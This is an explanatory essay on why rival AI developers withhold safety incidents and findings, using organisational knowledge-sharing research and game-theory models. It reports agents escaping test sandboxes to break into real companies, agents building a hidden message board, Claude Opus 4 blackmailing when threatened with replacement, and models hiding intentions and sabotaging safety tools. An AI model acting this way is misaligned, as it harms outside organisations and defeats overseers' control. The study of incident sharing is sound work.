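# Why competing AI developers hold back safety incidents and findings, and whether rewards can change that

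## What AI developers could share, and with whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, learn a great deal about how those models fail. Much of that knowledge would be useful to the other companies, which build similar systems by similar methods and can expect similar failures. But these developers compete, and one that finds a fault in its own system can often keep it secret. Why developers withhold this knowledge, and whether rewards could persuade them to share it, are fairly new questions about AI. Researchers who study organisations have long asked similar questions about employees who withhold knowledge from their colleagues.

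On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little human supervision) in a test of how well they could attack computer systems. Two days later Anthropic, which runs similar tests, began to search its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

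All three cases involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Irregular also worked for other developers. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI reported a further break-in through the same contractor, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on a weblog. Google was the last to disclose, confirming in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the same fault had caused those cases and that the labs concerned had known since late July.

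Four developers had the same weakness in their tests, and Anthropic found its own because a competitor, OpenAI, had published an embarrassing account of a different one. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that nobody had closed. Anthropic needed to know only that such a thing could happen, and therefore what to search for, not the technical details of OpenAI's failure. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, and a company with no reason to look could easily have gone on missing them.

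The shared contractor makes this example unusually clear, but models from different developers also fail in similar ways without one. In 2025 tests, Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated company and threatened to replace it. The model committed blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, and The Jerusalem Post reported similar patterns in other providers' models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and unpublished information to that study, which METR released in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

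One developer's failure is evidence of how another's system might behave, but not proof. Claude Opus 4.7 went on attacking after it had recognised that its target was real. A newer research model at Anthropic stopped in the same situation, and Google says Gemini did too. A rival that reads about such an incident learns where to look in its own records, and may find a milder or more serious problem there.

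### Incidents, near misses and safety findings

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused real harm or took a seriously unsafe action outside its permitted bounds. The most serious of Anthropic's three cases meets both criteria, because Claude extracted credentials from a real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The newspaper's sources said that every application was incomplete and that the department processed none of them.

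Some events could be classed as either incidents or near misses. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into somebody's open-source project and created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. That outcome would make it a near miss, but "incident" seems the better description of the agent's conduct, since it had gone through with the attack and an outsider had to warn that the code was malware.

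A *safety finding* is a result about how models fail, or how to make them safer, that does not depend on any single event. Anthropic published one in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding exercises from Claude's development began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

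Investigating an incident often yields findings. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traced part of its agents' behaviour to tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board, which they had improvised to help one another inside a third-party package manager that OpenAI hosts internally. A rival can use this finding even if it has no interest in the Hugging Face incident, by checking what its own agents do when a task has no solution. Anthropic has made a similar case for publishing concrete examples of misbehaving agents, because developers and evaluators can then measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

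These are working definitions, and there is still no agreed definition of an "AI incident". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 and, for their own purposes, counted near misses as one type of incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that they still differed on whether events that do no harm count as incidents.

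| Source of the definition | What it covers | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public catalogue | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes |
| OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | No |
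| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only under the deception clause |

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, adopts California's definition. Whether Google's three break-ins count as incidents depends on the definition used. They easily meet the AI Incident Database's definition, but probably not California's, because nobody was hurt and no account suggests that Gemini deceived Google. They meet the OECD's if entering a company's systems uninvited is a harm in itself.

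The OECD's own monitor, which uses AI to sort news reports, is inconsistent on this question in its two entries on the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the event as harm to property and disruption of operations. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no actual damage but still calls the event an incident. Yet the OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains.

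Incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of them had hit the same organisation. In September, Mills (2026) used the same word in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* for a vastly larger set of events under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The older meaning of "security incident" also fits these cases badly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the damaged system. In the break-ins of 2026, the developer's own model carried out the attacks, so the company with the most to report was not the victim.

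### Sharing, reporting and response

Developers can share what they know through several channels that people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they agreed to share some safety information with one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities by timing, direction and purpose.

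*Information sharing* is the continuous, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that everyone can learn and prevent the next failure. In *incident reporting*, a developer notifies an authority within a fixed period after an event that meets a set definition. A law usually requires this so that the authority can oversee the industry. *Incident response* means containing and repairing the damage while the event is still unfolding, and who talks to whom depends on the circumstances. For example, Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its search found the first suspicious runs.

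The Forum favors voluntary sharing of near misses, arguing that if the law required a formal report of every anomaly, the volume would obscure the serious cases. That concern is reasonable, though the Forum's own members would have to file those reports. Under voluntary sharing, outsiders hear of a near miss only if the developer chooses to disclose it. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Governments have not filled this gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

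The Forum's scheme has no separate category for publication, even though publication had the most visible effect that summer. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI made a public announcement, then published a post urging other labs to run their own searches.

### Who tells whom

A developer's risks and gains from sharing a safety incident or finding depend on who receives it. Rivals can use the information directly in their own tests and training. A government can use it to warn others, write rules or penalise the developer. The public includes customers, journalists, independent researchers and people who may want to sue, and anything published also reaches rivals and governments. Sometimes a developer can reach everyone who needs the information only by publishing it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in July it was releasing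 preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened". Nobody could have listed all those defenders in advance.

A developer can also tell some people about an incident without publishing it. Google contacted the three companies whose systems Gemini had entered and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, but published nothing. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Willison, Google held that the events did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it determined that the targets were real. Google confirmed the events only after the newspaper contacted it. Public databases cannot make up for this lack of disclosure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts these databases, which hold what somebody has published or volunteered, with developers, which can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

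A company can share information officially, in a public post or a notice to a regulator, but a team inside it may know things that the company's leaders do not. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. A clean-up erased it by accident, and agents rebuilt it within days. The team's knowledge had to be shared within OpenAI before the company could tell anyone else. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

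An individual employee may also speak to an authority or a journalist against the employer's wishes. The employee then faces consequences that the company does not, such as losing a job. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, cites recent firings at OpenAI as a reason not to rely on self-policing in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

A legal duty to report incidents to the government can give a developer a reason to tell its rivals less. Suppose that an agent escapes a test environment but does little once outside, and the developer's safety team cannot tell whether the law requires a report. The team would like to warn its counterparts at rival companies, but a written warning could serve as evidence that the developer thought the event serious, and so trigger the duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum expects that companies "will rationally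 limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements.

Wei and Heim describe a related conflict in their review of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. An agency that fines companies for what they admit in voluntary reports, for example, may deter them from reporting.

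## Unable to share and unwilling to share

A developer may be unwilling to describe a failure it understands because it fears a fine, or unable to describe one because it has not noticed the failure or cannot explain it. Stanford organisational researchers Pamela Hinds and Jeffrey Pfeffer examined both problems among employees in "Why Organizations Don't 'Know What They Know'", the opening chapter of *Sharing expertise* (2003), edited by Ackerman, Pipek and Wulf. Keary (2004), in the review *Sharing Expertise*, summarises the chapter as showing that people face deep-rooted cognitive and motivational limitations when they try to share what they know.

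People may fail to share knowledge because they are unable to pass it on (a *cognitive limit*) or because they are unwilling to (a *motivational limit*). A remedy for one does little for the other. For example, a bonus will not help engineers explain a skill they have never put into words, and a writing course will not persuade engineers to share what they know if they expect to lose a promotion by helping a colleague.

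### What experts cannot explain

People who know a subject well often explain it badly. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. The researchers suggest this is because experts organise their knowledge around general principles, while a novice needs specific instructions about which wire goes where.

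Other knowledge has never been put into words. Heinz and Rice (2009), in *An Integrated Model of Knowledge Sharing in Contemporary Communication Environments*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy easily, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to reproduce elsewhere. They cite Hinds and Pfeffer among those who think that information technology handles explicit knowledge better than tacit knowledge. At an AI developer, a log of the commands that an agent ran and the fix for a badly configured test are both explicit. An experienced tester's sense that something in a transcript looks wrong is mostly tacit, and a shared database would capture little of it.

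Some evidence suggests that the ability to share and the willingness to share are separate. Van den Hooff and Huysman (2006), in *Limits to Managing Knowledge Sharing*, surveyed 541 people at six organisations, including a brewer, a law firm and a municipality. They expected three things to make people more willing to share: trusting relationships, knowing who needs what, and finding it easy to explain and understand. Only trusting relationships did, while the other two affected how much people actually shared, whatever their intentions. This result needs confirming on new data, because the original model fitted badly and the researchers revised it after seeing the answers.

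### Why people keep knowledge to themselves

Moser (2017), in *The Influence of Feedback and Expert Status in Knowledge Sharing Dilemmas*, cites Hinds and Pfeffer among the researchers who identified motivational obstacles to sharing, and blames such obstacles for the frequent failure of companies' knowledge-management projects. Moser describes the problem as a social dilemma in which each person does best by withholding knowledge, although everyone would do better if all shared. Expertise takes effort to acquire, but once experts share it, colleagues who made no such effort can use it, and the experts may get no credit for what the group achieves. Experts may also lose status, because a skill that others have learned no longer sets them apart.

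Employers sometimes make sharing even less attractive. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* describes companies that give two units nearly the same task and wait to see which does it better. Managers in one unit then gain when the other does badly, so they have a reason not to help it.

Sharing also takes time. *Sharing Knowledge and Expertise* (Ackerman, Dachtera and colleagues, 2013) describes a consulting company whose partners wanted to collect the firm's knowledge in a repository. The junior consultants who had to write the entries got nothing for their time or effort, and the company had trouble getting them to contribute. It later began to reward them.

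Ordering people to share may not work either. Heinz and Rice cite Hinds and Pfeffer, who claim that enforced rules and formal processes can hinder sharing. They also cite a 1990 comparison of online groups at work, in which people who joined voluntarily took part more than people whose employer required them to join.

Moser tested the role of motives in two experiments, with 96 and 192 participants. Some participants had expert status and others novice status. Moser varied whether feedback on performance was individual or collective, and public or private. Experts contributed most when feedback was both individual and public. They had just as much to contribute under the other feedback conditions, so the difference came from what they stood to gain.

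### The evidence against blaming motives

Managers tend to blame motives when knowledge fails to spread. Heinz and Rice cite a 1998 survey of 431 American and European organisations, in which 54% named getting people to change their behaviour as one of the main difficulties. The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996), which studied 122 attempts to copy a successful practice from one unit of a company to another, at eight companies including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Szulanski sent questionnaires about each transfer to the source unit, the receiving unit and a third party, and got 271 back in total.

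The questionnaires covered nine possible barriers and five measures of difficulty, such as delays, overspending and unexpected problems. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which combines each set of measures into a weighted total and chooses the weights that make the two totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

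| Possible barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Reasons for the practice's success are unclear | 0.34 |
| Source and recipient have a distant, laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
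| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient has trouble making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Szulanski classed the three largest barriers as knowledge problems. The source's unwillingness to share, which corresponds to Hinds and Pfeffer's motivational limits, had the smallest weight. Szulanski concluded that companies relying only on incentives were probably addressing the wrong problem, and would do better to improve their units' ability to learn and the relationships between units.

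The figure of 0.05 is too uncertain to show that a source's motivation hardly matters. The main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, and Szulanski warns that only the three largest weights are likely to be stable. The measure of the relationship may also have captured some unwillingness to share, since people who distrust each other tend to communicate badly.

The way Szulanski selected the sample is a more serious problem. He accepted only companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to do so, and he acknowledges that the study missed most aborted transfers. It would also have missed any unit that refused to share from the start, because there would have been no transfer to study.

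Szulanski's figures cover transfers inside companies, which limits what they can show about rivals. Two units of Chevron have the same owner, who profits when either improves. If nearly every source in a sample is fairly willing to share, differences in willingness cannot explain much of why some transfers go badly. Willingness could still determine whether Google tells OpenAI anything. Szulanski also notes that confidentiality and legal obstacles are typically fewer inside a company than between companies.

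Szulanski asked the companies for practices that required many people to coordinate, which are hard to copy even with a willing teacher. Much of what one AI developer could tell another about an incident is far simpler. News of OpenAI's break-in was enough by itself to prompt Anthropic's search. The leading developers build similar systems, so they usually have the background to understand such a warning. Inability to explain is therefore an unlikely reason for withholding one.

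A safety finding can be much harder to pass on. Suppose a developer has found a way to train its models not to hide their intentions, but does not know which part of the training produces the effect. Even if its researchers published everything they did, a rival with different data and training methods might fail to reproduce the result. Szulanski's barriers would then apply between companies too, and paying the developer to publish would not remove them.

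### Hiding knowledge that somebody has asked for

In *Knowledge hiding in organizations*, Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) studied the outright refusals that Szulanski's sample would have missed. They define *knowledge hiding* as deliberately withholding knowledge that someone else has requested. According to strategy+business' *When Knowledge Sharing Turns to Knowledge Hiding*, such refusals help explain why companies get less than they hoped for from knowledge-sharing software. Across three studies, Connelly and colleagues identified three forms of hiding. Distrust predicted all three, although each also had its own causes.

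In *evasive hiding*, an employee gives a partial or misleading answer, or promises a full one later without meaning to provide it. A company can do this through a spokesperson. Suppose a rival's safety team asks a developer whether its agents have ever escaped from a test. The developer replies that its test environments follow industry standards and that it will share more later, but never does.

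*Rationalised hiding* means refusing a request for information and giving a reason, which may be true. An employee might say that the boss wants the information kept confidential. A company can offer many more reasons, such as a continuing investigation, a customer contract or legal advice. Google's reported reason for not announcing its break-ins was that they had done no harm. This sounds like rationalised hiding, but no account mentions anyone asking about them before a newspaper did. Connelly and colleagues distinguish hiding from *knowledge hoarding*, in which people keep knowledge that nobody has asked for. Hoarding is probably the more common problem among AI developers, because a rival seldom knows enough to ask the right question.

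An employee who is *playing dumb* pretends not to know the answer, but a person who issues a false denial for a company may believe it. In early July, for example, OpenAI's leaders could honestly have denied that their agents had a message board. A company can also deliberately avoid finding out, whereas employees cannot easily forget what they already know. If managers decide not to search old test records because they fear what they would find, their later denials will be truthful.

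### From employees to companies

Hinds and Pfeffer wrote about people who work for the same employer. Applying their ideas to rival developers requires checking several assumptions that hold for employees but may fail for companies.

An employee can usually decide whether to tell a colleague something, but when an engineer knows about a failure, executives and lawyers may decide who else hears of it. The knowledge first has to reach them, which is the kind of transfer within a company that Szulanski studied. Cognitive limits may be a bigger obstacle here than between the safety teams of two developers. Executives can lack the background to see why an odd pattern in a test log matters, much as Szulanski's receiving units lacked the background to absorb a new practice.

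Employees also care about status and resent going unrewarded. This part of the theory does not transfer directly to companies, which have no feelings, but customers, investors and job applicants do respond to a company's reputation. A developer that admits an embarrassing failure may lose business, much as an expert who gives away a skill loses standing. Either loss can discourage sharing, but a remedy aimed at hurt pride would not reduce the developer's risk of losing business.

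Employees' interests may differ from the company's. Researchers may want to publish a finding because it would help their careers or because they think other developers need it. An engineer whose mistake left a connection open may prefer that nobody hears of it, even when the company would gain from being candid. Lawyers know that a plaintiff could use an admission against the company. The company's willingness to share depends on who makes the final decision, and a reward for the company may never reach the person who is holding back the information.

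Competition is stronger between companies than between colleagues. An earlier version of the chapter, Pfeffer and Hinds (2001), *Why Organizations Don't Know What They Know*, opens with the observation that competitive success depends increasingly on knowledge and less on financial or other "hard" assets. That gives a company reason to spread knowledge among its own units but keep it from rivals. A chief executive whose units withhold knowledge from each other can change how the company ranks and pays them, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have no common boss. A government can order them to report, but it cannot make one developer profit from another's success as a common owner would.

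Sharing is easier for companies than for individual colleagues in two ways. Moser points out that novices cannot repay an expert with knowledge of their own, so experts must look for another return, such as recognition. Leading AI developers are all experts, and each learns things the others would like to know. They can also put an agreement in writing, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum did in 2025, while colleagues who ask each other for advice mostly rely on trust. A contract does not remove distrust, but it can limit how a recipient may use the information and who else may see it.

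Finally, an employee is usually free to answer a colleague's question about work, but a company may have promised a customer confidentiality, or a court may have ordered it to keep evidence private. Such a company could be able and willing to share but not allowed to, and the division into cognitive and motivational limits leaves out this possibility.

### Sorting undisclosed failures

Four questions, asked in order, separate the reasons why a developer might not have disclosed a failure to a particular recipient:

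1. Did anyone with the authority to disclose the failure know about it? If not, the failure was *unnoticed*.
2. Could the developer describe the failure well enough for the recipient to act on it? If not, the failure was *not understood*.
3. Did a law, a court order or a binding contract prevent the developer from telling this recipient? If so, disclosure was *legally forbidden*.
4. Did the developer know about the failure, understand it well enough and remain free to tell? If so, it was *unwilling*.

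A reward for sharing can act directly on the cause only when a developer is unwilling to share, because only unwillingness is a matter of motivation. When a developer is unable to share, the remedy depends on the reason: better monitoring if the failure went unnoticed, more research if nobody understands it, and a change in the law or the contract if sharing is legally banned.

The order leaves out one possible obstacle, the lack of a way to share. Linda Argote, who studies knowledge transfer, told Carnegie Mellon University that donors and recipients of knowledge need an opportunity and a suitable mechanism as well as motivation. A small developer may have no contact at its larger competitors. The leading developers can use the Frontier Model Forum or publish, so the lack of a channel rarely explains their silence.

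The second question sets a low standard for incidents. A developer doesn't need to know what caused a break-in before warning others that their agents might do the same. A developer that is still investigating has good reason to delay a full explanation, but little reason to withhold a one-line warning.

Lawyers may warn a company that an admission could help someone sue it. That warning describes a risk of disclosure, not a legal ban, so a company that stays silent because of that warning is unwilling to share rather than unable. Where the law does forbid disclosure, the ban may cover only some of the facts. For example, a developer that cannot name a customer can often still describe how its agent got into the customer's systems.

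The Google case shows that whether a developer is unable or unwilling to share can depend on the date and the recipient. Google could not share Gemini's break-ins before it learned of them. It then understood them well enough to inform the three companies affected, and no published account mentions a legal ban on disclosure. Google was therefore willing to tell those companies but unwilling to tell the public until September. "Unwilling" does not imply bad faith, since Google may sincerely have believed that harmless events were not worth announcing.

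When a team knows about a failure but its leaders do not, the failure is unnoticed by the company, and the same questions then apply to the team. OpenAI's staff may not have recognised in May how serious the message board was, or they may have known and preferred not to raise it. Only the second would be a motivational limit, of the ordinary kind that Hinds and Pfeffer described between employees of one company.

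A failure can also go unnoticed because a developer has decided not to look. Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a developer that had never searched its test records for break-ins could say it had seen no reason to. The announcement gave any developer running similar tests a reason to search, and one that decides not to because it fears the result is unwilling to share rather than unable.

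## What a developer loses by informing its rivals

A developer that knows about a failure, understands it and is free to describe it may still keep quiet because it would lose more than it gained by telling a rival. The balance depends partly on whether the rival shares useful knowledge in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can show how two developers may both withhold what they know even though both would gain if both shared.

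### A game for two developers

Suppose that two developers each have one safety finding that the other lacks. Each decides whether to share without knowing what the other will do, and they play only once. Four quantities determine the results:

- *b* is the benefit of receiving the other developer's finding, such as an accident avoided or months of research saved.
- *s* is what sharers get back when a rival uses their finding. A serious accident at one company can bring new regulation or frighten customers away from AI in general, so fewer accidents anywhere help the whole industry.
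- *c* is the *competitive cost*, which is what a developer loses because its rivals can use what it shared.
- *e* is the *exposure cost*, which is what a developer loses in lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity by admitting a failure.

A developer that shares gains s and loses c + e, whatever the other developer does, so each does better by withholding when c + e > s. If both share, each also receives b, so both come out ahead when b + s > c + e. Both conditions hold when s < c + e < b + s.

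The table gives one developer's result in that case, with b = 6, s = 2, c = 3 and e = 2. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer shares** | +3 | −3 |
| **This developer withholds** | +6 | 0 |

A developer that shares alone gains 2 from a safer industry and loses 5, for a net result of −3, while its silent rival gains 6. If both share, each gets 6 + 2 − 5 = 3. But each developer ends up 3 better off by withholding, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each gets 0 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Moser described the same problem among employees.

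A promise to share does not solve the problem by itself, because a developer that breaks it gets a payoff of 3. Developers that expect to deal with each other again can stop sharing with one that cheats, but a single-round game does not include this possibility.

The dilemma exists only when a developer's total loss from sharing, c + e, is between s and b + s, which here means between 2 and 8. Below 2, each developer would share without any promise from the other. Above 8, both would be worse off if they both shared. A more useful finding raises b, which widens this range and means both lose more by staying silent, but it gives neither developer a better reason to share first.

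The waste grows with the number of developers. If four developers each held a different finding, and c and e did not grow with the number of readers, universal sharing would give each 18 + 2 − 5 = +15. A developer that withheld while the other three shared would get 18, so the gain from withholding is still 3. But if all four withheld, each would now forgo the 15 that universal sharing would give.

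The game also assumes that the developers have equally useful things to tell each other. A developer far ahead of its rival in safety research would learn little from an exchange. If its b were only 2, mutual sharing would leave it with 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, and it would refuse a deal that its rival wanted.

The exposure cost, e, includes only the extra loss from disclosing. If a newspaper is about to publish the story anyway, the developer will suffer most of the bad publicity whether or not it discloses, so e falls towards zero.

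### Some knowledge is cheaper to share

The competitive cost, c, varies widely with what a developer shares. Suppose a researcher finds a new way to trick every developer's models into ignoring their safety rules. The employer's own models are as vulnerable as anyone's, so it has no advantage to protect and c is close to zero. The cost rises a little if the employer fixes its models first, because it could then advertise the fix while its rivals remain exposed.

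At the other extreme, some training methods make a model both safer and more capable. For example, teaching a model to check its own work might reduce dangerous mistakes and also improve the software it writes. Even a rival that asked about the method for safety reasons could use it to win customers.

The table changes only c and keeps the other invented numbers as they were.

| What the developer shares | c | Result for a lone sharer | Result for each if both share |
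|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack that works on everyone's models | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| A monitoring method that took months to develop | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| A training method that also improves capability | 8 | −8 | −2 |

A developer that knows of a common attack neither gains nor loses by telling its rivals when they share nothing in return, so even a small reduction in the harm from exposure would make it better off sharing. It needs something in return to share the monitoring method, and even an equal exchange isn't enough for the training method.

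The value of b in the last row is probably too low, because a method that makes models more capable is also worth more to its recipient. With b = 9, mutual sharing would give each developer +1. But some of that higher b would come from customers taken from the sharer, and two developers cannot both gain customers from each other on net.

A developer may be able to share only the knowledge it loses little by revealing. For example, it can tell rivals that a certain kind of training taught its model to deceive, but keep the improved training recipe to itself. The rivals then know what to test for but still have to find their own remedy.

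Safety can also be a selling point, which raises c even for knowledge that doesn't improve capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Such competition gives every developer a reason to fund safety research, but it also gives the developer with the best research a reason to withhold it, because customers who care about safety have less reason to choose that developer once its rivals are equally safe.

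### Withholding without rivalry

Economists have studied a similar problem in computer security, where companies could protect one another by exchanging news of attacks. Around 2000, the US government encouraged them to form information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, built a mathematical model of two companies in such a centre. They deliberately left out rivalry, so neither company in the model gains when the other suffers a breach.

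In the model, company 1 chooses its security spending x₁ to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is company 1's loss if a breach occurs, x₂ is company 2's spending, and θ₂ is the fraction of company 2's security knowledge that it shares. P, the probability of a breach, falls as company 1 spends more or receives more from company 2, with diminishing returns. Company 2 faces the same problem with the roles reversed.

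Gordon and colleagues first suppose that the centre can force its members to share. In one of their examples, two companies would spend 10 and 8 if they shared nothing. When company 1 has to share a quarter of its knowledge and company 2 half, they cut their spending to about 7 and 6.3. Both are exactly as secure as before, because the knowledge each receives makes up for its lower spending. Their combined costs would be lower still if they spent 6.4 and 8.5, but neither considers how its spending benefits the other.

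If the companies can choose how much to share, they share nothing. A company that shares more lets its partner spend less on security, so the partner has less knowledge to share in return. This raises the sharing company's own costs. In terms of the two-developer game, c and e are both zero here, but s is negative, so a company still loses by sharing.

This result depends on other people's knowledge replacing a company's own efforts, or at least not increasing them. Gordon and colleagues call the opposite case unrealistic, yet OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records. A warning about an unsuspected danger can make the recipient work harder, whereas a finished solution is more likely to save it work. The model therefore fits the sharing of safety methods better than the sharing of incidents.

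Sharing can even make a company less secure. In another of the paper's examples, a company that receives its partner's knowledge cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off, because the savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. An AI developer might make the same choice about an accident that would harm outsiders, whose losses it would not count.

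Gordon and colleagues also designed a remedy. The centre would charge each company for the other's actual losses, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the other's expected losses if both shared fully and spent the ideal amount. Each company would then want to minimise the two companies' combined costs, and if both shared and spent ideally, the charges and payments would cancel out on average. The centre would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects the chance of a breach. Nobody can yet estimate such things reliably for AI accidents.

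Evidence from the period fits the prediction that companies will withhold information. The researchers cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. But the survey cannot confirm the model's explanation, because companies afraid of bad publicity would also have stayed silent.

### When rivalry encourages sharing

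*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes rivalry again and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two companies sell similar but not identical products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and what fraction of its security information to share, then sets its price.

In this model, sharing can hurt a company because the information may leak and alarm its customers. Gal-Or and Ghose give an example from January 2003, when Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing its information to outsiders, and eventually stopped working with CERT. Sharing also helps a company because customers have more confidence in it when they know that a competitor is helping it to prevent breaches.

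The model predicts that companies will share *more* when customers can more easily replace one product with the other. When a company shares information, demand for its rival's product rises and the rival charges more, so the sharer can raise its own price without losing as many customers. Companies whose products are close substitutes benefit most from this, since they would otherwise compete hardest on price. Larger companies also share more, because they earn the extra margin on more sales.

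One company's sharing encourages the other to share. If one company joins the sharing scheme before the other, it shares more than it would if they joined at the same time, because it knows that its rival will follow. In the two-developer game, by contrast, neither developer can change the other's best choice.

These results hold only if sharing raises demand for the rival's product. If it lowers that demand, neither company shares anything. Either could happen with AI. News that two developers are jointly fixing a fault might reassure the customers of both, but a vivid account of an agent breaking into a stranger's computers might make people distrust every developer's agents.

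Gal-Or and Ghose's model also predicts more sharing when the information reduces a rival's fixed costs, and less when it reduces the cost of each unit sold, because the rival can then afford to cut its price. An AI developer might therefore be readier to share a test that everyone runs once before releasing a model than a cheaper way of checking every answer the model gives. Gal-Or and Ghose wrote about computer security, and nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers.

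Two features of the AI industry count against Gal-Or and Ghose's hopeful result. Developers compete on how capable their models are as well as on price, and the pair's economic model does not account for shared knowledge that makes a rival's product more capable. Gal-Or and Ghose also accept that a company may not benefit from joining a sharing scheme if it loses its advantage to a rival whose product customers see as more secure, which is roughly the position of a developer known for safety.

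Even when companies share information, they share less than would be best for them jointly, and the amount that is best for them jointly is still less than the amount that is best when customers' interests also count. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage companies to coordinate what they share, but stop them from using the arrangement to fix prices.

### Sharing during a race

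A race to build a very powerful AI could have far higher stakes than an ordinary contest for customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between several teams. Each team randomly receives a capability level between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

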